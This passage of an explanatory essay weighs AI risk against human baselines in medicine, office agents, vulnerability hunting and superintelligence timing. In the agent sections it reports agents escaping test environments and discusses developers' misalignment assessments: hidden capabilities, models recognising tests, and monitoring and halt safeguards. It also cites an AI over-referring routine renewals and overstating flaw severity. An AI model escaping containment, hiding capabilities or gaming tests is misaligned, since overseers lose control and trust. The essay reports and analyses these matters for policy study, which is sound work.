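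The latest version, from 2026, focuses on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that consult medical literature before answering. Following their advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored a policy of doing nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems.

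Wu and colleagues conclude, like Kohane, that the harm of the status quo has to count too. AMBOSS, the company whose product had the 2.9% rate, now uses "compared with what?" in its publicity. But it is easy to do better than doing nothing, and these patients had a much better alternative than that. Each case began with a primary care doctor who was already treating the patient and had asked a specialist for help.

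The result also depends on whether one counts cases or errors. In the version that the researchers released in December 2025, doing nothing again put more cases at risk of severe harm than any model did, but the weakest models made more severe errors in total, about 40 against 29 for doing nothing. This is possible because one case can contain several errors. Doing nothing already includes every possible omission, so the weakest models' extra errors must have been harmful recommendations. Someone choosing between a weak model and no care would have to decide whether a second severe error in the same patient makes things much worse.

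The difference between omission and commission also affects who counts as a new victim. If a patient would otherwise get no care, an AI that fails to order a vital test leaves them no worse off, unless its advice reassures them so much that they stop looking for help. In that case, only its harmful recommendations create new victims. If the patient would otherwise see a doctor who would have ordered the test, the omission creates a new victim too. Since most of the severe errors are omissions, how much of the harm is new depends largely on what care patients would otherwise get.

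The researchers point out that these percentages aren't rates of injury to real patients. A language model graded the advice strictly, often marking an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well have added without being told. But all the models did worse when the researchers changed case details that should have made no difference to the advice.

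### AI without the doctor

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of the argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August. They argue that AI working alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, including doctors who use AI. They limit the claim to five cognitive tasks: drawing out relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030, and perhaps much of it.

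A doctor who checks an AI's work could make care less safe. Suppose an AI gets 90 cases in 100 right, and a doctor reviewing its work overrules it 12 times. If 4 of those changes correct a mistake and 8 replace a right answer with a wrong one, the pair gets only 86 right. The more accurate the AI is, the fewer mistakes there are to catch, and the better the doctor has to be at telling them apart from correct answers to improve the results.

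Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the essay's evidence for this effect. A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments of people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved the results when people alone did better than AI alone, but when AI alone did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's. One explanation is that people tend to override an algorithm even after learning it is more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. The essay also argues that doctors who rely on AI will lose some of their skill, which would widen the gap between them and the AI.

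The essay has to establish as well that AI alone already does better than doctors, or soon will. Medical Economics gives figures for four of the studies it cites:

| AI system | Test | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE | Taking a medical history in 159 simulated consultations | 85% rated favourably | 50% rated favourably |
| OpenAI's o3 | Putting the correct diagnosis first in complex cases | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases |
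| Microsoft's diagnostic system | Diagnosing 56 difficult cases within a budget | About four times as many correct | Cost per case higher than the AI's |
| A voice-based AI | Adjusting insulin for patients with type 2 diabetes | Median of 15 days to the right dose | More than 56 days |

These are large differences, but the comparisons are not always fair. The doctors in Microsoft's test could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Kohane's question weakens the case for the AI here, because the doctors patients actually see can look things up. The insulin study was a randomised trial in real patients, but the figure measures how quickly they reached the right dose, not their later health. Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that in a few recent studies doctors did as well as AI or better, for example in diagnosing an intermittent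 heart rhythm disorder.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI health company. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, which makes one of the systems in the table. Both companies could gain if regulators stopped requiring a doctor's involvement.

Researchers with fewer such interests tested the claim about doctors and AI in NOHARM, although several of them have consulted for Google or Google DeepMind. They recruited 101 American physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources only, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone, as Emanuel and colleagues would predict.

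The physicians could have done much better, though. Those who used the GPT-5.4 assistant sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored the assistant's responses in those same conversations, so the physicians must have had some useful ideas that the AI missed. That suggests finding a better way for doctors and AI to work together before removing the doctors. It also isn't clear how much of the AI's lead would carry over to patients, because the scoring rewards thorough written plans, and a busy doctor may not write down follow-up that seems obvious.

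The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects AI-only care. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, its chief executive, John Whyte, says doctors must stay involved because health care is delivered to people. He doubts that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them, and he denies that performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine. This is a reasonable objection to replacing doctors altogether, but a weak one to an essay about five cognitive tasks, because Whyte does not dispute that AI might perform those tasks with fewer errors. The AMA also represents doctors, so it has an interest of its own.

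Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician and one of the researchers behind NOHARM, gives a more damaging reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He separates the process of care, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, from the outcome, such as whether the patient recovered. Hospitals have spent decades improving measurable processes, often without improving outcomes. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which an AI assistant improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the main outcome.

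Emanuel and colleagues could answer that the Kenyan clinicians still made the decisions and may have ignored good advice. The trial does not test AI working alone. But nearly all the evidence that AI beats doctors is about process, and in Kenya better process did not lead to healthier patients. Better paperwork, or even a better diagnosis, does not by itself make the risk balance positive.

### How regulators weigh benefit against risk

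Medical law already contains something close to a positive risk balance. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether a device is safe and effective partly by weighing its probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation permits only risks that are acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient. It also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as they can without making that balance worse, a requirement close to ALARP.

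Regulators make this judgement for a stated use in a stated group of patients. This approach works well for a program that looks for tumours in mammograms, but not for a chatbot that will discuss any symptom with anyone, because the chatbot's benefits and risks depend on who is asking and what about. The manufacturer also has to show that its device works, however bad existing care is. In the United States, manufacturers take a shorter route for many devices by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That test resembles GAMAB, with an older device as the comparator instead of a doctor.

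American law also treats software that gives advice differently from software that acts alone. Since 2016 it has exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided that the professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that acts alone. This matches Wachter's distinction, but if Emanuel and colleagues are right, the exemption encourages companies to build advisory systems, which are the inferior kind.

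### Utah's prescription renewals

Renewing prescriptions is routine but risky, and Utah is testing AI that does it alone. Since January 2026, the state has let a start-up called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal law reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived those requirements and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

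A patient confirms their identity online and acknowledges a notice that they are dealing with AI. A chatbot then asks about their medicines and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a treatment, and it cannot renew controlled substances, injections or drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

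The state planned to reduce human review in stages. According to Healthesystems, doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check renewals afterwards, and later they check only a random sample. In a separate pilot run by a second company, Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests, and then more than 99% on the next 1,000.

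Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the reviewer asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

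Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 2 renewals that neither doctor approved on the information available, and it referred about 9 patients unnecessarily. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. Neither the 91% nor the more generous 97% would meet Legion's standard of 98%. However, doctors also disagree with each other, and the second reviewer usually sided with the AI. The results don't show how often the same reviewers would object to an ordinary doctor's renewals, which a fair comparison would require. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

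The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that no serious safety incident had come to the state's attention after about three months. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Even if none of 250 patients had a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as about 1.2%, based on the standard 95% confidence limit.

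The strongest defence of the pilot is that ordinary renewals are not very careful either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether Doctronic should have to see each patient's full medical record, notes that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they barely know, and that pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on past dispensing alone. Requiring the full record would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services do not meet, and could shut out people without a regular doctor, by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah.

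The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison has limits, since an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them. Missing information also matters most in chronic illness, because the right dose can change with a patient's kidney function or blood pressure. The office decided to encourage access to records without requiring it, but it tightened other rules. It proposed removing flecainide and other drugs for abnormal heart rhythms from the list, and asking about signs of bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. It also told Doctronic to drop a clause denying liability for malpractice and to exempt renewals from its cap on damages, which was set at $200 or six months of fees.

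The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes roughly 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. If that share applied to deaths, it would come to about 37,500 a year. But Pavelle's figure includes people who cannot afford the drug, and easier renewals would not lower its price. Nobody has shown how many of these deaths AI renewals would prevent, so the estimate is mainly a reason to test them.

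In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board, which had not been consulted, called for the pilot's suspension. The board wrote that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that without this patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that someone is getting worse. Both describe renewals as a careful doctor would handle them, whereas the state's AI office describes them as they often happen. The choice between these standards is the same as the choice between the careful driver and the average one. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot exists to find out whether the AI is safe enough for temporary relief from the rules.

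Doctronic was still in its first phase in August, but by October four companies were running pilots in Utah's experiment, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, were also taking part (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### A licence for clinical AI

In *JAMA* in 2026, Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed that the state license AI that does a doctor's work, as it licenses doctors. They consider the FDA's framework for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems" (quoted in Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails*, 2026). The FDA has since considered assessing generative AI devices much as examiners assess physicians, in an August discussion paper. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*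 (2026).

A licence would hold the AI to a standard of competence instead of comparing it with an average doctor. No medical board would license a candidate who made dangerous mistakes just because some practising doctors make more. A licence can also limit what its holder may do, require a period of supervision, and be withdrawn. Utah's phases already work a little like this, with supervisors checking fewer and fewer of the AI's decisions, as they would with a junior doctor.

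The analogy is weaker for the examination. Language models do extremely well on tests of medical knowledge, yet NOHARM found advice with the potential for severe harm in up to a quarter of cases. Examiners would therefore need to test directly for dangerous advice, because a model could pass an exam written for people and still give it. A developer can also replace a licensed model overnight with one that examiners have not tested. And a widely used model can suffer a common-cause failure, in which a single flaw affects patients wherever the model is used, while one doctor's errors affect only that doctor's patients.

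Doctronic's founders argue that the greater danger is to keep relying on a health system that cannot meet demand. This is the argument from delay again, and the shortage of doctors gives it some force. But Wachter and Emanuel both want a licensing system for AI that treats patients on its own. Wachter expects the best care to come from doctors using AI. Emanuel expects it to come from AI alone, but he still does not treat better average performance as enough to let AI practise.

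## The case for AI agents that make fewer mistakes than people

Doctronic's chatbot is an AI agent with one narrow job, but other agents have far more freedom. Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, which develops it, according to a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that is summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

People defend handing over this much work in three ways. Some argue that an agent should take over a task if it makes mistakes less often than staff, as Emanuel and colleagues do for five tasks in medicine. Developers argue that a new model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. Anthropic also argues that agents make software safer because they find its flaws before attackers do. Only the first argument is based on comparing a machine with the people it replaces, and it is the closest to the case for driverless cars.

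### Error rates and total harm

In a hypothetical example, a clerk takes 1,000 actions a week and gets 2% of them wrong, while an agent in the same job takes 10,000 and gets 1% wrong. The agent has half the clerk's error rate but makes 100 errors a week to the clerk's 20, because it takes ten times as many actions.

The harm also depends on what happens after a mistake:

$$H = N\,p\,(1-c)\,s$$

*N* is the number of actions, *p* is the share that are wrong, *c* is the share of errors that somebody catches in time, and *s* is the average harm from an uncaught error. A comparison of error rates covers only *p*. This limitation matters less for cars, because a robotaxi drives roughly as fast as a person and crash rates are already measured per mile.

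An agent can do worse than a person on all the other terms. Offices design their checks around human mistakes and human volumes. A manager may know where clerks tend to make mistakes and have time to check 1,000 entries, but not 10,000. If the manager catches 90% of the clerk's errors and 70% of the agent's, 2 of the clerk's errors and 30 of the agent's get through each week. Agents also often have wider permissions, because working across a company's systems requires access to all of them. An agent might delete records that the clerk could not have opened. If that doubles the average harm per error, the agent does thirty times as much harm as the clerk. To do no more harm than the clerk, it would have to get only one action in 3,000 wrong.

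An agent's speed causes a separate problem, because errors often come in runs. If a clerk who makes 25 entries an hour and an agent that makes 250 both misunderstand a rule that applies to every entry, the agent will make ten times as many wrong entries in an hour. An average error rate is also a poor guide to rare, severe failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026; Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

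The obvious reply is that volume multiplies the benefits too, since the clerk gets 980 actions right and the agent gets 9,900 right. The strength of this reply depends on what would have happened to the extra work without the agent. If the firm has exactly 1,000 invoices a week, the agent makes 10 errors where the clerk would have made 20, and with equally good checks and the same permissions, the lower error rate means less harm. But if the agent also takes on 9,000 tasks that would otherwise have been left undone, all 90 errors in them are new.

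Those 90 errors may well be worth accepting, but a positive risk balance can show this only if the extra work prevents harm, as renewing a prescription might prevent a stroke. Sending 9,000 extra marketing emails prevents no harm, so anyone defending it has to weigh the harm from errors against profit or convenience. That is an ordinary cost-benefit argument, and it requires putting a value on harm, a step that a positive risk balance avoids. The benefits are also likely to grow more slowly than the number of actions, since people tend to give an agent the most useful work first.

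### When rival models are the comparator

The marginal risk of a release is the total risk with it minus the total risk without it. If a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's model, a new one adds little risk, even if both are dangerous. This argument is reasonable for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. It is less convincing for accidents, because a new agent adds its own mistakes unless its users would otherwise have relied on a similar agent.

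Developers' policies contain parts of this reasoning. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic states the aim that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", judged from the perspective of the whole world. It adds that "the risks to society depend on the actions of many developers", and version 3.1, adopted in April, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic also commits to publishing regular risk reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the reports cover both overall and marginal risk and give the company's reasons for continuing.

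Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Under the basic rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy models with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", whatever other developers do. But somebody has to decide what is sufficient, and what rivals have already released could easily influence that decision.

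A problem arises when every developer judges the risk of its own model against what the others will release. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models ready. Each expects the other four to release, so each calculates that its own release will add almost no risk. All five then release, and the public faces the full risk.

The same thing can happen gradually. If each release may add up to 5% to the existing risk, every riskier model makes the next developer's test easier, and the total risk after 20 releases can reach about 2.7 times its starting level. GAMAB would not permit this, because it allows no increase in risk. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers also avoids the problem, because releasing a worse car does not make the test easier.

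Reporting overall risk alongside marginal risk lets outsiders see that many small steps have added up to a large one, but it does not oblige anybody to stop. Calvin complains that the 2026 policy gives up Anthropic's earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also defends the company's wider strategy of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by building AI responsibly. Amodei believes the company has much more influence when its models are among the most advanced.

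If he is right, a calculation of marginal risk should include that influence. He can point to some evidence, such as Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. But any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most developers probably think they are.

A shared limit would remove the problem, since every company would have to meet a fixed standard. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff in September whether rival companies might agree to pause together. OpenAI later proposed a series of capability thresholds where developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more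 capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, but it has not settled where the first threshold should be. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models by itself, which it said hurt its competitive position. So a developer can stop without an agreement, at least for a short time.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

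In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. In its first update, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

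The number of known software flaws has grown. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's count of CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, passed 100,000 in November. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of 100,222 by 13 November. A different count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

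Applying that steady 1.4% to these totals gives about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026 and about 670 in 2025, so the number of flaws that attackers use would have doubled as well. Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, presumably because they define exploitation more narrowly, but they also found an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total.

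Google's researchers think that attackers are using AI mainly to study patches. A patch reveals the flaw in the old version, which helps attackers break into the computers of people who haven't installed it. Some of these people become victims only because the patch was released, since attackers might never have found the flaw otherwise.

Suppose that 100 organisations use software with 1,000 undiscovered flaws. If no agents search for the flaws, attackers find 10 and use each against all 100 organisations, which makes 1,000 attacks. Now suppose that agents find all 1,000 flaws and the developers publish patches. Attackers study the patches and exploit 14 of the flaws, but only against organisations that have not updated. If 40 organisations are slow to update, there are 560 attacks, so the search has done more good than harm. If 80 are slow, there are 1,120 attacks, and the search has made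 things worse. In this invented example, the number of exploited flaws rises from 10 to 14 in both cases, so that number alone cannot show whether the search helped.

Organisations typically take three months to patch exploited security flaws, according to a Moody's finding reported in an October headline in the magazine that published Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

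Attackers have exploited few of the flaws that Anthropic found. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) credits the company with 442 catalogued flaws, two of which attackers exploited. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) had reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than it helped attackers exploit them. The low rate of exploitation suggests that these searches have enabled few attacks, but it does not show that they have prevented many. Most of the flaws may have been fixed in time, or may never have been worth attacking.

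Finding a flaw also does no good until someone fixes it. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws as it stood on 2 November. Poireault reports that the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the maintainers of open-source projects, so about 4% had been fixed. Anthropic had found 37,966 possible flaws, most of which were not yet in the ledger. In the previous two months, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

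Garrity's figure is probably too harsh. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts published fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, or about 12%, whether or not the maintainers answered the report. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can also fix flaws in their own products without appearing in the ledger, so outsiders may not see the largest benefits. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and has its own interest in the comparison.

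Even 12% leaves a large backlog, which carries some risk. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people are finding the same flaws, attackers can find them too. This is a good reason to search early, but also a reason not to find flaws much faster than people can repair them.

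The delay comes largely from human review, because there are too many findings to check, as with the manager's 10,000 entries in the earlier example. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws from open-source projects and had manually reviewed about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were of low severity. Claude also tends to overstate the danger. Garrity found that it rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In late October, curl began accepting reports of low and medium severity only in public, where attackers can also read them.

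KIberblick runs a much smaller search, and its staff check every finding before they report it. They have reported 120 flaws, and maintainers have fixed 96 (80%). Anthropic's search led to more than six times as many fixes, so the larger volume did bring more benefit. But maintainers received about eight reports from that search for every fix, compared with 1.25 from KIberblick. The projects and the flaws may differ a lot, and KIberblick is advertising its own work. Still, careful checking seems to greatly reduce the burden on maintainers, though it means finding fewer flaws.

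These figures make it plausible that agents have prevented more attacks than they have enabled, especially at large companies that patch quickly, but nobody has counted the prevented attacks.

### How developers argue that agents are safe enough

Misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, is a much worse kind of failure than a wrong invoice. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

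Anthropic bases this rating on four claims: its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities; the expected harm from known misalignment is low; severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely; and if something does go wrong, monitoring and other safeguards are likely to limit the damage in most of the cases considered. These claims cannot go straight into the formula for a risk balance because they use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. They also concern the absolute chance of a catastrophe, not whether human staff would do better. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

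METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

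METR considered the models safe largely because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This complicates the argument from error rates, which holds that an agent becomes safer as it becomes more capable because it makes fewer mistakes. A better model could make fewer mistakes with invoices and still be more dangerous overall, and a record of its everyday errors would not reveal the added danger.

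Outsiders also have trouble checking these arguments. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and gave Anthropic the right to veto it, although the company removed nothing. METR had more access for a separate assessment of how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

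OpenAI relies on successive layers of protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in closed environments during research, testing and monitoring them when staff use them, and adding protections against misuse on release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which limits the damage a fast agent can do, but only once somebody has noticed the problem. OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, before they continue the most advanced training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

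Anthropic is more explicit about benefits. Besides the aim in its scaling policy, its August report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Those benefits depend on what would happen if Anthropic were not at the frontier, so they belong to the argument about rival developers. To show that an agent is safer than the staff it replaces, a company would need something closer to Waymo's crash data, with counts of the harm agents do in a given job and the harm people did in the same job before.

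## The case for developing general AI sooner

Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) doesn't exist yet, so it has no safety record. People who want it soon compare it with ordinary mortality, meaning deaths from disease, ageing and accidents, rather than with human workers. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths, but superintelligence might also kill everyone.

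The world has a little over 8 billion people, so a 1% chance that superintelligence kills everyone is equivalent to about 82 million expected deaths, as many as ordinary causes produce in 16 months. If successful superintelligence would end ordinary deaths, a 16-month delay breaks even when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The arithmetic resembles RAND's for driverless cars, but a fleet of cars kills a fairly predictable number of people each year, and engineers can learn from the early crashes. The 82 million expected deaths from superintelligence represent a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that nobody does.

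Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cause deaths. He called deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented a form of murder. He did not estimate how many people AI might kill, so his argument covers only one side of the risk balance.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom tries to estimate the risks of both building superintelligence and not building it. Bostrom is a philosopher who became well known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and he still takes that danger seriously. His paper responds partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI and argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone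 dies", since everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades.

Bostrom compares developing AI to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use and in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. Without surgery, the heart patient might live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient might also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

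Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He takes the average person to have about 40 years left. He then supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

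$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60, the right-hand side would stay at 40, and the threshold would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure is based on average life expectancy, which obscures how much the possible outcomes differ. At a risk of 96%, life expectancy would be 56 years, which is better than 40, but that average combines a 96% chance that everyone dies immediately with a 4% chance that they live for 1,400 years on average. Very few people with 40 years left would accept those odds.

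Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk either. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that the same calculation would permit killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the rest. Bostrom answered that the model does not show a 97% risk to be "acceptable", only that life expectancy rises at risks up to that level under the stated assumptions. The misreading is understandable, since his table of these thresholds is titled "Acceptable AI-risk".

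### How long to wait for a safer launch

Developers can wait while safety research lowers the risk, rather than choosing between launching now and never launching. Bostrom therefore uses his next model to find the best time to launch. In this model, people die at a constant rate $m_0$ before launch and at a much lower rate $m_1$ after a successful launch. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate *s* as safety research advances.

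Suppose the current risk is *p* and the developers consider waiting a little longer. Waiting lowers the risk by $sp$, which improves everyone's chance of a very long life. But meanwhile a fraction $m_0$ of people die each year, and each of them loses a $1-p$ chance of that life. Waiting is worthwhile while the gain exceeds the loss. After a small correction for the time people live while they wait, the two are equal when

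$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + s}$$

Developers should wait until the risk has fallen to $p^*$, or launch at once if it is already lower.

With $m_0 = 1/40$, $m_1 = 1/1400$ and *s* = 0.10, the top of the fraction is about 0.0243 and the bottom is 0.125, so the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches 19.4%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. Bostrom's appendix writes the same rule as a waiting time:

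$$t^* = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+s)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

His table gives 9.4 years for this case. The figure differs slightly because his "10% a year" means the risk falls by exactly a tenth each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of 10.5%. The risk at launch is then 18.6%.

In this example, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years, half of 1,400. Waiting 9.5 years raises it to about 900, even though about a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch.

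Faster safety progress can either lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best choice in Bostrom's table is to launch at once if the risk falls by 1% a year or less. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50% a year, and 1.7 years at 90% a year. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime, while very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest waits come from a high starting risk and slow progress, such as 58 years for a risk of 99% that falls by 0.1% a year. If that risk does not fall at all, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

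The table also has a misprint. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, it gives the same 14.3 years as for a starting risk of 80%. A reader who rebuilt the model got 31.4 years, which matches the formula.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

These sums treat a year of life more than 1,200 years from now as worth the same as next year. Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% a year, assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, and allows for people who dislike gambling with their lives. The table applies these changes cumulatively to one case, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the thresholds in the second column follow from the formulas in his appendices.

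| Model | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
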